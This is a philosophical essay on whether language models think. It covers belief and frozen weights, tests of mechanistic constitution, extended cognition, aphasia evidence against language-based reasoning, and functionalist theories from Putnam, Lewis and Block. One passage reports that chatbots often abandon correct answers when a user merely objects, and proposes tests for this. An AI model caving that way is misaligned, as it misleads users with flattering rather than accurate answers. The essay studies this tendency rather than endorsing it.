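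One argument concerns motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone acts. A fact can count in favour of an action without being anyone's motivating reason for it. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but you may eat them only to please your parents. Suppose a user objects to a model's answer and the model changes it. On this argument, the objection can be the model's own reason for the change only if the model believes what the user said. This holds whether motivating reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, because nobody can act for a reason without some such grasp of it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and these do not change during a conversation. So the model cannot come to believe what the user said, and the objection cannot be its reason.

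The other argument answers the less demanding proposal that it may be enough for the objection to shift the model's attention to the relevant clue. Transformers have a component called attention, which computes how much each token matters to each of the others, though this may not be attention in the psychological sense. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, Gottlieb and colleagues say that we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer attends irrationally if a conclusion drawn from a prejudice makes them look only for flaws in certain applicants' CVs. We would therefore need to know that the model makes inferences before we could treat its attention as evidence that it does. So talking to a model, at best, teaches us nothing about what kind of mind it has.

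The argument from frozen weights is the weaker of the two. It concerns standing beliefs, which a person keeps even while asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts, and they don't show that these must be stored in the weights. The user's sentence changes the model's internal activity for as long as it remains in the input, so that activity is the natural place to look for a passing judgement. People with severe amnesia can follow an objection and withdraw a claim for that reason, even though they forget the exchange ten minutes later and form no lasting belief. Many models also now work inside a harness that saves notes and feeds them back in later sessions, so a correction can outlast the conversation without any change to the weights.

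The conversation also casts doubt on the premise that only extinction and counterconditioning can change a model's transitions. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that talking to a model seems to be neither. They could reply that it changes no transition, since the weights stay the same and a fresh copy of the model would repeat the original mistake. But within the conversation the model no longer goes from the clues to the cat. If that does not count as a change, they need to explain why a change must be permanent, because the contrast between lutefisk and bananas was about whether reasons have any effect. If it does count, the premise is false as they state it.

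None of this shows that the model revised its answer for a good reason. Chatbots often give way when a user objects, whether or not the objection is sound, so the model may have been responding only to disagreement. To test this, one could tell the model that its answer is wrong because Ines was born in May, or ask "Are you sure?" after it has answered correctly. If it changes its answer just as readily, the first revision is poor evidence of reasoning. If it changes its answer only when the objection bears on the puzzle, and does so with zibs and wugs too, association becomes a much less likely explanation, because no stored link connects Ines with a dax.

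A stored link also has trouble explaining the original answer, since nothing in the training text connects Ines with a parrot. Gottlieb and colleagues could appeal to links between more general patterns, such as between puzzles of elimination and the option left over. But a link that works for any names and pets, and that reverses when someone inserts "not", does what a rule would do. Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that some part of a model might infer without the model itself doing so, just as a person's visual system makes something like inferences to work out the shape of an object while the person just sees it. For people, we can separate what the person does from what happens in the early stages of vision. Nobody has drawn that line for a language model, and it is not clear that a part of the model, rather than the model itself, solves the puzzle.

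Tests that vary the evidence step by step are more informative than a single conversation. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) took models of how people accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices, and fitted them to the behaviour of language models. When the language models wrote out a chain of thought, they moved closer to the human pattern in both respects. This is evidence about behaviour, and the underlying process could still differ from ours. The language models also still differ from people in how they gather information, but this limitation does not count against inference under any of the three theories, since someone who asks poor questions can still reason well from the answers.

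## What it takes for a process to be part of thinking

A critic who defends P2 needs a candidate for M. It might be a set of built-in rules like those Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, or a network in the frontal lobes. Philosophers of science have developed tests for whether one process is part of another, mainly by looking at how neuroscientists work. A critic could apply these tests to any candidate.

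*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the example of a tiny roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. We can explain this response by what came before it, such as the evolution of the species, or by what happens inside the worm, where a touch-sensitive neuron fires, signals pass through other neurons to the ones that control movement, and muscles contract. These internal events are constituents of the response. The worm's reproductive organs are not, even though they are also inside it. A mechanism is therefore always a mechanism for some activity, such as backing away or feeding, and not for the worm as such.

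A constituent does not cause the activity it belongs to, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's example that speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak the first half of it.

### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. It is enough to show that something is a constituent of a system's activity if three conditions hold:

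- It is a part of the system.
- Some change to what the part does changes what the whole system does.
- Some change to what the whole system does changes what the part does.

A mouse that has had a mild shock in a cage will usually freeze when it returns there, which suggests that it remembers the shock. The hippocampus is a part of the mouse, deep in its brain. If researchers damage it soon after the shock, the mouse freezes much less in that cage. If they leave it intact and put the mouse back, particular cells in the hippocampus become active as the mouse remembers. The hippocampus therefore meets the conditions for being part of the process of remembering.

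The blood supply should not count as part of thinking, since it only keeps the brain going. Craver discusses a memory task in which people see the beginning of a word and complete it. Their hearts have to beat for them to do this, but completing a word does not drive the heartbeat, so Craver classed the heart as a background condition. He also considered the small rise in blood flow that brain scanners detect when someone performs a task. The task changes the blood flow, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task, so the rise merely accompanies it.

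But "blood flow in the hippocampus" seems to pass after all if we don't distinguish these cases, because cutting it off stops the remembering and remembering changes it. The change that stops the task, however, is a near-total loss of blood, while the task produces only a slight increase. Craver restricted his conditions to circumstances relevant to what we want to explain, which may be enough to exclude a mouse with no blood in its brain. The test as I have listed it needs some such restriction to give the right answer.

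### An objection and a revision

Craver's test relies on what philosophers call ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on one thing affects a second thing only through the first. If a single switch turns on both a lamp and a heater, pressing it is a poor way to find out whether the lamp warms the room, because the heater also affects the temperature.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole to see what happens to its parts. A mouse cannot start remembering unless something inside it changes, so whatever makes it remember must also change some of its parts. The remembering cannot cause that change, because a whole does not causally affect its own parts. Putting the mouse back in the cage is like pressing the switch. If this is right, no experiment can meet Craver's last condition as he stated it.

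Craver and colleagues reply that the experimenters never intervened on the whole in that sense. They treat an activity as a process with a beginning and an end. In the memory example, it begins when the mouse enters the cage and ends when the mouse freezes. Experimenters bring about the beginning, look at what happens in the middle, and see whether the end follows. On the revised test, these results are jointly enough to show that something in the middle is a constituent:

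- When experimenters start the process but block the part's activity, the end changes or does not happen.
- When they stimulate the part directly, the end happens.
- When they start the process and let it run to its end, the part is active along the way.
- The activity that they block or stimulate is of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that occurs naturally.

Neuroscientists have done all of this with the hippocampus. In 2012, for example, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice learned to fear one cage. When they later used light to activate those cells while the mice were in a different cage, the mice froze. The regular pulses of light only roughly matched the cells' natural firing.

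The matching requirement also rules out blood flow, because a near-total loss and a slight increase are not in the same range. Craver and colleagues illustrate the requirement with the worm. Brushing its head with a hair makes a touch neuron fire faster but cannot kill the neuron, whereas extreme stimulation of the neuron can.

### How far the revision succeeds

The revision answers the 2016 objection, since each experiment now tests an ordinary claim about an earlier event causing a later one. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, complain that the revision leaves only causal claims. Constitution was supposed to be a relation between a whole and its parts, different from causation, but Craver and colleagues now equate it with lying causally between a beginning and an end. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes the same complaint. It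 matters less for P2 than for a general theory of explanation, because the revised account still separates the steps of a thought from what prompted it. When someone adds 27 and 38, carrying the 1 comes between receiving the numbers and giving the answer, while the shopkeeper's question that prompted the sum comes before.

Baumgartner and Casini also describe a formal case that passes the revised test when it should fail. In a biological version, a brain area might respond to the cage only in hungry mice, and influence freezing only in well-fed mice, where it is active for some other reason. Experiments on a mix of hungry and well-fed mice could produce every result on the list, even though the cage never makes any mouse freeze by way of that area. Baumgartner and Casini point out that scientists can already remedy this by keeping conditions stable and blocking the other routes from beginning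 to end.

A more serious difficulty is that the test cannot rule anything out, because Craver and colleagues offer it as sufficient but not necessary. They give two examples of constituents that it misses. Removing one kidney may not change the concentration of the blood, because the other takes over, yet both kidneys normally help to regulate it. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but stimulating the bracket won't make the bicycle go.

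But if the bracket is a constituent of cycling, it's hard to see why the heart is not a constituent of remembering. Baumgartner and Casini raise the same problem using gravity and road friction, which cycling also depends on. Counting only parts of the bicycle would exclude gravity, but the revision had dropped the requirement that a constituent be part of a larger object. Restoring that requirement would still not exclude the heart, which is part of the mouse.

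Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that turns the 2016 objection into a definition. Roughly, a part is a constituent of an activity if it belongs to a smallest set of parts such that nothing can change the activity without changing at least one part in the set. This theory does exclude some parts, including the bicycle's bracket, but scientists can only support a claim that certain parts are constituents by repeatedly trying, and failing, to change the activity without changing any of them.

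So the revision is a coherent way to gather evidence that something is a constituent, but only if experimenters control the conditions. It does not draw the line Craver originally wanted between constituents and supports. A critic could use it to argue that M is part of human thinking, but not to show that something else is not part of it.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. More generally, they held that if a process outside the head works in a way we would call cognitive if it happened inside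 the head, we should call it cognitive.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accused Andy Clark and David Chalmers of confusing coupling with constitution. Otto and his notebook affect each other, but so do a mathematician and a pencil, and we don't conclude that the pencil is thinking. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the notebook is a tool Otto uses when he thinks.

Craver's test cannot settle this by itself. Baumgartner and Casini report that several supporters of extended cognition have tried to use it, including one who used the revised version to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of how its user predicts the structure of proteins. They reply that a test that can only give a positive result is biased towards the supporters. The experimenter also has to choose an activity to test, because a mechanism is always a mechanism for some activity. If the activity is getting to the museum,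 Otto's notebook and his shoes may well both be constituents. To find out whether the notebook is part of his *thinking*, we already need to know which activities are thinking. Adams and Aizawa need to know this as much as Clark and Chalmers do, because they cannot say that the notebook is merely coupled to a cognitive process without saying where that process stops.

Philosophers call the missing criterion a "mark of the cognitive". Adams and Aizawa proposed that cognitive processes involve states with original meaning and belong to particular kinds, which psychologists discover by studying people. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but Otto's notebook preserves every line equally well.

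Clark answered that we would not deny that a Martian had memory just because its memory lacked the quirks of ours. He also pointed out that people can reason by imagining diagrams whose meaning depends on convention, so not everything involved in thinking seems to have original meaning. Adams and Aizawa could reply that only some of what is involved needs to have it. But their appeal to human psychology is a version of P2, and they need an independent reason to think that only the kinds of process found in people are cognitive.

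Other proposals do not mention human mechanisms. Robert Rupert counts a process as cognitive if it belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that contribute to many different tasks. That probably excludes the notebook, but a language model's network contributes to everything the model does, so it might qualify. Mark Rowlands holds that a cognitive process transforms information to make more of it available, produces representations, and belongs to a subject. A critic who accepts this would have to ask whether a language model is a subject. Some biologists and philosophers require much less, counting any flexible coordination of sensing and acting as cognitive, which might include what bacteria do. Colin Allen has argued that cognitive science can proceed without defining cognition.

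None of these proposals is generally accepted, so a critic who adopts one has to defend it and cannot treat it as an established account of cognition.

### One kind of thinker and every kind

Even if neuroscientists overcame all these difficulties and established that M is a constituent of human reasoning, P2 would not follow, because it is a claim about every possible thinker. Craver and colleagues say they developed their account for particular cases and leave extending it to types of mechanism for future work. Experiments on enough mice can support a conclusion about mice in general, but they don't show what another kind of animal must have to remember.

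A bicycle's spindle would easily pass the revised test, because turning it directly moves the bicycle and stopping it from turning prevents pedalling from doing so. Yet a scooter can carry its rider without pedals or a spindle. Similarly, octopuses learn and remember without a hippocampus, so the hippocampus is a constituent of remembering in mice but not of remembering in general.

Craver and colleagues mention one way philosophers might extend the account to types. A component could be a necessary member of a group of parts that is sufficient for the activity, even if other groups would also be sufficient. A type of activity can then have different constituents in different systems, which philosophers call multiple realization.

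A defender of P2 therefore needs more than experiments on people. They must also argue that thinking requires M as photosynthesis requires light.

### The argument from aphasia

In The Verge, Riley made the best-known recent argument from neuroscience against thinking in language models, which relies on generalizing from people to all thinkers. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, quotes the conclusion that the models are "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language" and do not perform the separate process of reasoning. Riley's main scientific source was *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024).

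Fedorenko and colleagues review studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, such as from a stroke. Some of these people have great difficulty with words and grammar but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, solve logical problems and work out what someone else believes. For example, people with aphasia who see 123 paired with 321 recognise that 456 should go with 654 (The New York Times, 2024).

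Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers find each person's language network by comparing brain activity during language use with activity during a similar task without language, such as reading lists of invented words. They then measure the same areas while the person does something else. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the network is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, tests of working memory and the reading of computer code. Other areas, some very close by, respond instead. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, combined brain scans with tests of people with severely impaired language. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, these people could do well on the logical tasks, and the scans showed that such tasks do not engage the language areas.

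Using both methods is important. Brain damage is like the experiment that blocks a part, and it has the same weakness as removing a kidney, because another area might have taken over. Scans of healthy people make that less likely. Scans alone can mislead in the opposite way, because an area may be active without being needed. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network responded when healthy people made judgements about events without using words. However, two people with extensive damage to that network, neither of whom could name a single picture aloud, could still do the task.

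Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, used magnetic pulses to inhibit part of Broca's area, which is associated with grammar, in 15 healthy adults. In one task, the participants judged whether sentences such as "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given Z by Y" describe the same event. In another, they judged whether two statements built from "if", "or" and "not" were logically equivalent. Afterwards, accuracy fell by about 5% on the language task and rose by about 12% on the logic task, and the difference was statistically significant. Practice may explain the rise. Inhibiting another area, which the researchers expected to matter for logic, had no significant selective effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that logic does not depend on this part of Broca's area than evidence of what it does depend on.

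Not all the evidence agrees. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, patients with severe comprehension problems did badly at sorting cards by a rule they had to discover, while many whose main difficulty was grammar did well. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* that some reasoning tasks activated language areas in native signers. Fedorenko and colleagues can reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring systems together, so one person who reasons well without language is more informative than several who have lost both. This is a good reply where such people exist, but the two patients in the study of events still understood many single words. The evidence that reasoning is independent of grammar is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is independent of every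 kind of word meaning.

Fedorenko and colleagues also describe the reverse dissociation, in people with certain genetic disorders or brain injuries whose language is largely intact but who have trouble reasoning. These cases are a sound reason not to infer from a chatbot's fluency that it can reason. They are much less relevant when the evidence is a correct solution to a hard problem, because the people in these studies failed at such problems.

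In humans, then, the evidence makes the language network a poor candidate for M, and other areas are better ones. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, a study of 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain, found that frontal lobe damage impaired both kinds of reasoning, particularly when it was on the right.

To extend the argument to language models, Riley needs P3, the claim that the models lack whatever does the reasoning in people and have only a counterpart of the language network. The evidence about brains does not show this. The word "language" refers to a set of brain areas in "language network" but to training material in "language model". That material includes mathematics and computer code, which do not engage the human language network very much. Training a network to predict proofs may build something quite unlike the brain areas that people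 use to understand sentences. Studies of aphasia cannot show whether it does, because that depends on what is inside the models.

*The Larger Language Mistake* similarly distinguishes separation in the brain from separation of information. People may reason and speak with different brain areas, but their writing still carries traces of their reasoning. The reply goes too far, however, in concluding that a system that can process language can therefore draw inferences from the structure of that language, because a model might learn to reproduce the traces without learning to reason. Hope Kean, who led the 2026 study, takes a more cautious view in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. Kean suggests that the difference in architecture may help explain where language models succeed at reasoning and where they fail.

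Even if P3 were true, Riley would still need P2. The patients show that *people* reason with something other than their language network, but it doesn't follow that anything that reasons must use the same thing. Likewise, the mice did not show that octopuses need a hippocampus. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves argue that complex thought does not require language partly by citing problem-solving by crows, elephants and cephalopods. An octopus has no frontal lobes, so if that evidence is good, thinking does not require a human frontal network either.

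## Whether thinking is defined by what it does

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a thought because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that connects it to a system's inputs, outputs and other states. An octopus has no frontal lobes, for example, but something else in it may play a similar role when it works out how to open a jar. If functionalists are right, P2 is false whenever M is a particular material or piece of anatomy. But they disagree about how much detail to include in a role, and some of their definitions would exclude language models.

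### Behaviour and brain states

Functionalists were responding to two earlier theories. One was logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are really statements about what people do or would do. "Amelia is thirsty" would mean roughly that she would drink if someone offered her water. Logical behaviourists modelled this kind of translation on mathematics, where logicians had redefined numbers as sets. Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behaviour*, points out that the logicians had carried out their translation in detail, but nobody had found even one way to translate talk about minds.

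One reason is that what people do depends on many of their mental states at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. We can't say how Gene's belief will affect his behaviour without mentioning what he wants, or how his wants will affect it without mentioning what he believes. Psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning minds ran into the same difficulty. Their rats worked for food partly because the experimenters had kept them underweight, and the obvious explanation, that the rats were hungry, refers to a mental state.

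Putnam also imagined "super-spartans", people who have trained themselves for ideological reasons never to wince or scream. They feel pain as we do but mention it, if at all, in a pleasant, even voice. Putnam concluded that pain is the normal cause of wincing, not the wincing itself. The same goes for thinking, since someone can work out who keeps the parrot without ever saying so.

Identity theorists looked for the inner cause in the brain. They proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. This theory can account for thinking that doesn't show in behavior, but it implies that creatures without our kind of brain states cannot share our mental states. Putnam thought octopuses were very probably a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces his argument through fifty years of debate.

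### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam's alternative was to think of a mental state as something like a state of a computer. Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten. It has two internal states, S1 and S2:

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
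|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing and go to S2 | Give a Coke and go to S1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke and stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel and go to S1 |

If you put a nickel into a machine in state S1, nothing comes out, but the machine moves to state S2. If you then put in another nickel, you get a Coke. The same coin has a different effect because the machine is in a different state.

The table specifies everything that makes a state S2. In one machine S2 might be the position of a lever, and in another an electric charge. As a crude picture of the theory, Block suggests calling S1 a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel, though no functionalist believes that a Coke machine wants anything. Functionalists claim that a vastly larger table of the same sort would describe a person, and that the person's mental states are states in that table.

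*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) replaced fixed instructions with probabilities, so that a person's state and sensory inputs determine how likely each next state and movement is. On this account, an organism must have the right kind of organisation to feel pain, which Putnam thought would include something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience. It must also receive a certain kind of input, normally from sensors that detect damage.

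Putnam admitted that everything has such a table under some description, so his theory explains little until someone specifies the right kind of table. Beliefs and desires raise a further problem. The Coke machine is in only one state at a time, but a person may believe that it is raining, want some coffee and remember a telephone number simultaneously. A single state in the person's table would have to cover all of these at once. Two people who both believed that it was raining would therefore almost never be in the same state, and the table would not show what they had in common.

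### Lewis's definitions

David Lewis found a way to define many mental states together while keeping them distinct. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective telling the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z before, but they learn what the names mean from the story, because X is whoever did what the detective says X did. If the guests discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, it follows that X is Plum.

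Lewis proposed treating our beliefs about minds as a story of this kind. His method has four steps:

1. Write the whole theory of mental states as one long sentence, T[t], where t stands for the names of all the mental states. We must already understand the remaining words, which describe stimuli, bodily movements, and causes and effects.
2. Replace the names with variables, which gives T[x].
3. State that exactly one set of states fits: ∃₁x T[x].
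4. Define the mental states as the members of that set: t = ιx T[x], which means "t is the x such that T[x]".

The statement that at least one set of states fits, ∃x T[x], is the theory's "Ramsey sentence", after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Here is a toy theory with one belief, one desire and one action. Rain in front of a person's open eyes causes the belief that it is raining. Putting on expensive clothes causes the desire to stay dry. The belief and the desire together cause the person to pick up an umbrella, but neither does so alone. When we replace the belief with x and the desire with y, we get:

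∃x ∃y (rain before the eyes causes x, and putting on expensive clothes causes y, and x and y together cause picking up an umbrella, but neither does so alone)

On this theory, someone believes that it is raining if and only if two such states exist and that person is in the first, x. The definition contains no mental words, and it correctly counts Gene, who is in x but not in y, as believing that it is raining.

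The toy theory is too simple, because a robot with a rain detector, a fabric detector and an umbrella holder would satisfy it. Block makes a similar point about a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of someone saying "ouch". An adequate theory would need many more connections. For example, a person who believes that it is raining also expects wet streets, closes the windows and doubts anyone who says it is dry outside. Functionalists expect that nothing can satisfy a rich enough theory without having the mental states it describes.

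A theory as long as this will contain mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, we can still work out who Y is. Lewis therefore lets the names apply to whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough, but he does not say how near that is. A language model never gets hungry and usually has no body, but it may fit much of what we say about believing and inferring, so whether it counts as thinking could depend on how close a fit is required.

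Functionalists also disagree about whether a mental state is the role or whatever fills it. Lewis explained his view with a combination lock in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966). A lock is unlocked when it is in the state that usually results from setting the right combination and usually causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. In one particular lock, the alignment of slots in a row of discs fills this role, so Lewis would say that being unlocked, for that lock, *is* the alignment of the slots. He expected scientists to identify human mental states with neural states in the same way. Other functionalists identify a mental state with the property of having some state or other that fills the role.

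Neither side supports P2. An electronic lock can be unlocked even though it contains no discs, and Lewis allowed that different states might fill the roles in different species or even in different people.

### Everyday and scientific psychology

The choice of theory matters a great deal in Lewis's method. Lewis used platitudes about the mind, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. For example, people generally try to get what they want, and someone who sees a dog in good light usually believes that there is a dog there. Philosophers call this version analytic functionalism. Psychofunctionalists such as Jerry Fodor instead take the roles from the best scientific psychology.

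*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the distinction to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of their observations, goals and plans. Developers design these records to interact in the way our platitudes say beliefs and desires do. For example, a record that the shop closes at six and a goal of buying milk together lead the program to order the milk before six. According to *AI Wellbeing*, analytic functionalism therefore predicts "more or less directly" that language agents can have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalism doesn't settle the question as quickly, because it takes the roles from an empirical theory of human cognition.

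Whether a model remembers something can depend on whether remembering is defined by what it does or by how it works. Suppose you tell a model that Ines is allergic to fur, discuss other things for an hour, and then ask whether she would like a kitten. The model answers that she probably wouldn't, because of her allergy. In everyday psychology, someone who remembers a fact can use it when it becomes relevant, so by that standard the model has remembered. Fodor's example of a psychological theory is that memories leave traces, which decay over time and respond in distinctive ways to stress or emotion. Your sentence stays in the model's input exactly as you typed it, so if trace decay is part of what remembering is, the model did not remember the allergy.

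A psychofunctionalist definition with this much human detail is a version of P2 in which M is a particular functional organisation rather than a kind of tissue. Such a definition could also include the built-in rules of inference that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. So a critic can accept functionalism and still argue that language models do not think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws a related distinction between AI systems that aim only to match what a mental faculty does and those whose structure also follows that of the natural faculty. A system of the first kind might count as thinking on Lewis's account but not on a psychofunctionalist one.

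There are good reasons to want a scientific theory rather than rely on common knowledge, which is sometimes wrong and leaves out many mental states. Block mentions the taste of tannin, which wine drinkers recognise at once although most people know nothing about its causes or effects. Common knowledge also connects minds to movements of the body. Block imagines doctors removing people's brains for cleaning and keeping them in contact with their bodies by radio. If an accident destroyed someone's body during the cleaning, the brain might go on thinking without any of the usual connections to movement. Psychologists could count nerve signals as its outputs, but everyday psychology doesn't cover such a case. However, if psychologists end up with a theory very unlike our ordinary ideas about belief and memory, it may no longer be a theory of belief and memory.

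### Block's dilemma

Block argued in 1978 that every functional definition is either too liberal, because it includes things that have no mind, or too chauvinist, because it excludes things that have one.

To show that liberal definitions go wrong, Block imagines persuading the government of China to imitate your mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens receives a two-way radio and one simple instruction from the machine table that describes you. When satellites display a certain symbol and a certain signal arrives from an artificial body, the citizen sends a particular signal back and changes the symbol. Together, the citizens go through the same states you would and make the body behave as you would. A functionalist who relies on the table has to say that the nation has your mental states. Block finds this absurd, especially for states such as pain.

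The problem is worse if the definition does not specify what kind of inputs and outputs it requires. Someone rich enough to control Bolivia's economy could make its credits, debits and growth rates change in the same pattern as their own thoughts. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mind.

The example on the other side is a meeting with Martians. We trade with them, and each species watches the other's films and reads the other's philosophy journals. Psychologists from the two planets then find that the two species' underlying mental processes are very different. One species may store a great deal in memory where the other calculates, or reason from many axioms with a few rules where the other uses few axioms and many rules. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians do not think or want anything. They are counterexamples to P2 for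 any M that describes the details of human psychology, however abstractly.

Some functionalists reply that the nation would have a mind, and that we doubt it only because it is slow, strange and spread over a large area. Block agrees that speed is irrelevant, since we could discover intelligent beings so slow that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography. He also admits that a brain doesn't look like a promising place to find experience. But we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no comparable knowledge about nations.

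That answer depends on the nation's supposed experiences, and Block is much less sceptical about its beliefs. If the citizens reproduced human psychology in detail, beyond the connections everyone knows about, every true psychological theory about us would also be true of the nation. One citizen might file a record of a fact, and another might retrieve it when it was relevant. Block thinks we would then have good reason to say the nation remembered the fact, and doubts only that it would feel anything. The nation is therefore a serious objection to functional theories of experience, but Block does not use this version of it against functional theories of thinking.

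Putnam had tried to exclude such cases. To prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain, he stipulated that nothing capable of pain can have parts that are themselves organised in the way pain requires. Block responds by imagining tiny aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. You settle in their part of the universe and eat food made of these ships. After a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships full of aliens, but your brain works as it always did, and it is hard to believe that you have stopped thinking.

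Some psychofunctionalists reply to the charge of chauvinism that it is reasonable to reserve our mental terms for creatures psychologically similar to us. This position is consistent, but it makes the conclusion that language models do not think much less interesting. The conclusion would mean only that the models do not do what humans do in the way humans do it, which most of their defenders would grant.

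Block himself suggests a "universal psychology" with laws that cover all thinkers. Researchers would start with the creatures that seem to have minds and look for generalisations that are true of most of them, much as geneticists and linguists began with rough ideas of their subjects. If this worked, Block says, the dilemma would disappear. But he also thinks there may be no reasonable way to decide which systems to study. Language models raise this difficulty, because whether the laws fit them may depend on whether researchers included them at the outset.

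Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, combines the two kinds of functionalism. Everyday psychology describes the job that a mental state does, and scientific psychology identifies the part of the system that is central to doing that job. Old cathode-ray screens and newer liquid-crystal ones have very different machinery, but both have a component that lights up pixels, and Pober would identify the display with that component. Applied to reasoning, this view implies that a model could reason if some part of it did the same central job as the corresponding part of a person. We would still have to decide how similar the two parts need to be.

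Block also defends a more modest principle. If our only reason to think that a system has a mind is that someone built it to behave as we do, then differences in how it works underneath are reasons to doubt that it has one. Treating a difference in mechanism as evidence is more plausible than treating it as decisive. The principle has some force against a chatbot whose only claim to a mind is that it chats like a person, because its developers trained it on what people write. It has less force when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, since the model could not have copied the solution.

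### Thinking as a natural kind

P2 has better support from an idea about meaning that Putnam did much to develop. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Many philosophers judge that this liquid is not water. On this account, the word "water" always referred to the substance that people's samples were made of, even before they knew any chemistry.

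Putnam's earlier discussion of polio is closer to the dispute about language models. After researchers discovered that a virus causes the disease, doctors decided that some patients who had shown every symptom, but did not have the virus, had never had polio. In Putnam's view, the doctors did not change the meaning of the word. "Polio" had always meant the disease that was normally responsible for those symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. A defender of P2 can say the same about thinking:

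- N1: "Thinking" names whatever underlies the examples from which we learned the word, which are human.
- N2: What underlies those examples is M.
- Conclusion: Anything without M does not think, however well it performs.

On this view, a critic might be unmoved by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof is a symptom of thinking, and a symptom can have an unusual cause. Even before anyone has identified M, a critic can suspect that models do not think, just as a doctor could suspect that a patient with all the symptoms did not have polio. But the critic cannot confirm the suspicion until M is identified, and doctors could not confirm which patients had polio until the virus had been found.

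The first difficulty is in N2, because human thinkers share many underlying features, including neurons, frontal lobes, a certain functional organisation and perhaps built-in rules of inference. Chemists take molecular structure to be the nature of water because it explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Similarly, the best explanation of why people can solve new puzzles and correct their mistakes may be how their internal states are organised, rather than what those states are made of. In that case N1 and N2 lead back to functionalism. Putnam's own theory was of this kind. He proposed that pain is a functional state on the sort of evidence that supports the claim that water is H₂O, rather than as a claim about what the word "pain" means.

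The examples in N1 may also be too narrow. People have long said that dogs and crows think. If these animals are among the examples, M has to be something they share with us. The examples also might not have a single nature. Putnam's definition of a disease leaves open whether it has one cause or several, and jade turned out to be two minerals, both of which jewellers still call jade.

"Thinking" also probably doesn't work like "water". Many words apply to things because of what those things do, rather than because of their hidden nature. A mousetrap, for example, can catch mice with a spring or with glue. We can test which sort of word "thinking" is by comparing our reactions to imaginary cases. Many people who hear about XYZ say that it isn't water, but few who hear about Block's Martians would say that the Martians don't think. This is some evidence against N1, but it isn't conclusive.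 We probably picture the Martians as living, conscious beings, and a critic can say that this is why we credit them with thought.

Even if thinking is a natural kind, it may have no single essence. According to the property cluster theory, which Pober adopts from the philosophy of biology, members of a natural kind share properties that tend to occur together for some underlying reason, but no one property is essential. A tiger normally has four legs and stripes, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. The cluster for thinking might include drawing inferences, remembering, planning, learning and noticing one's own mistakes. On this view, a system that lacks one of these may still think, and some systems may be borderline cases.

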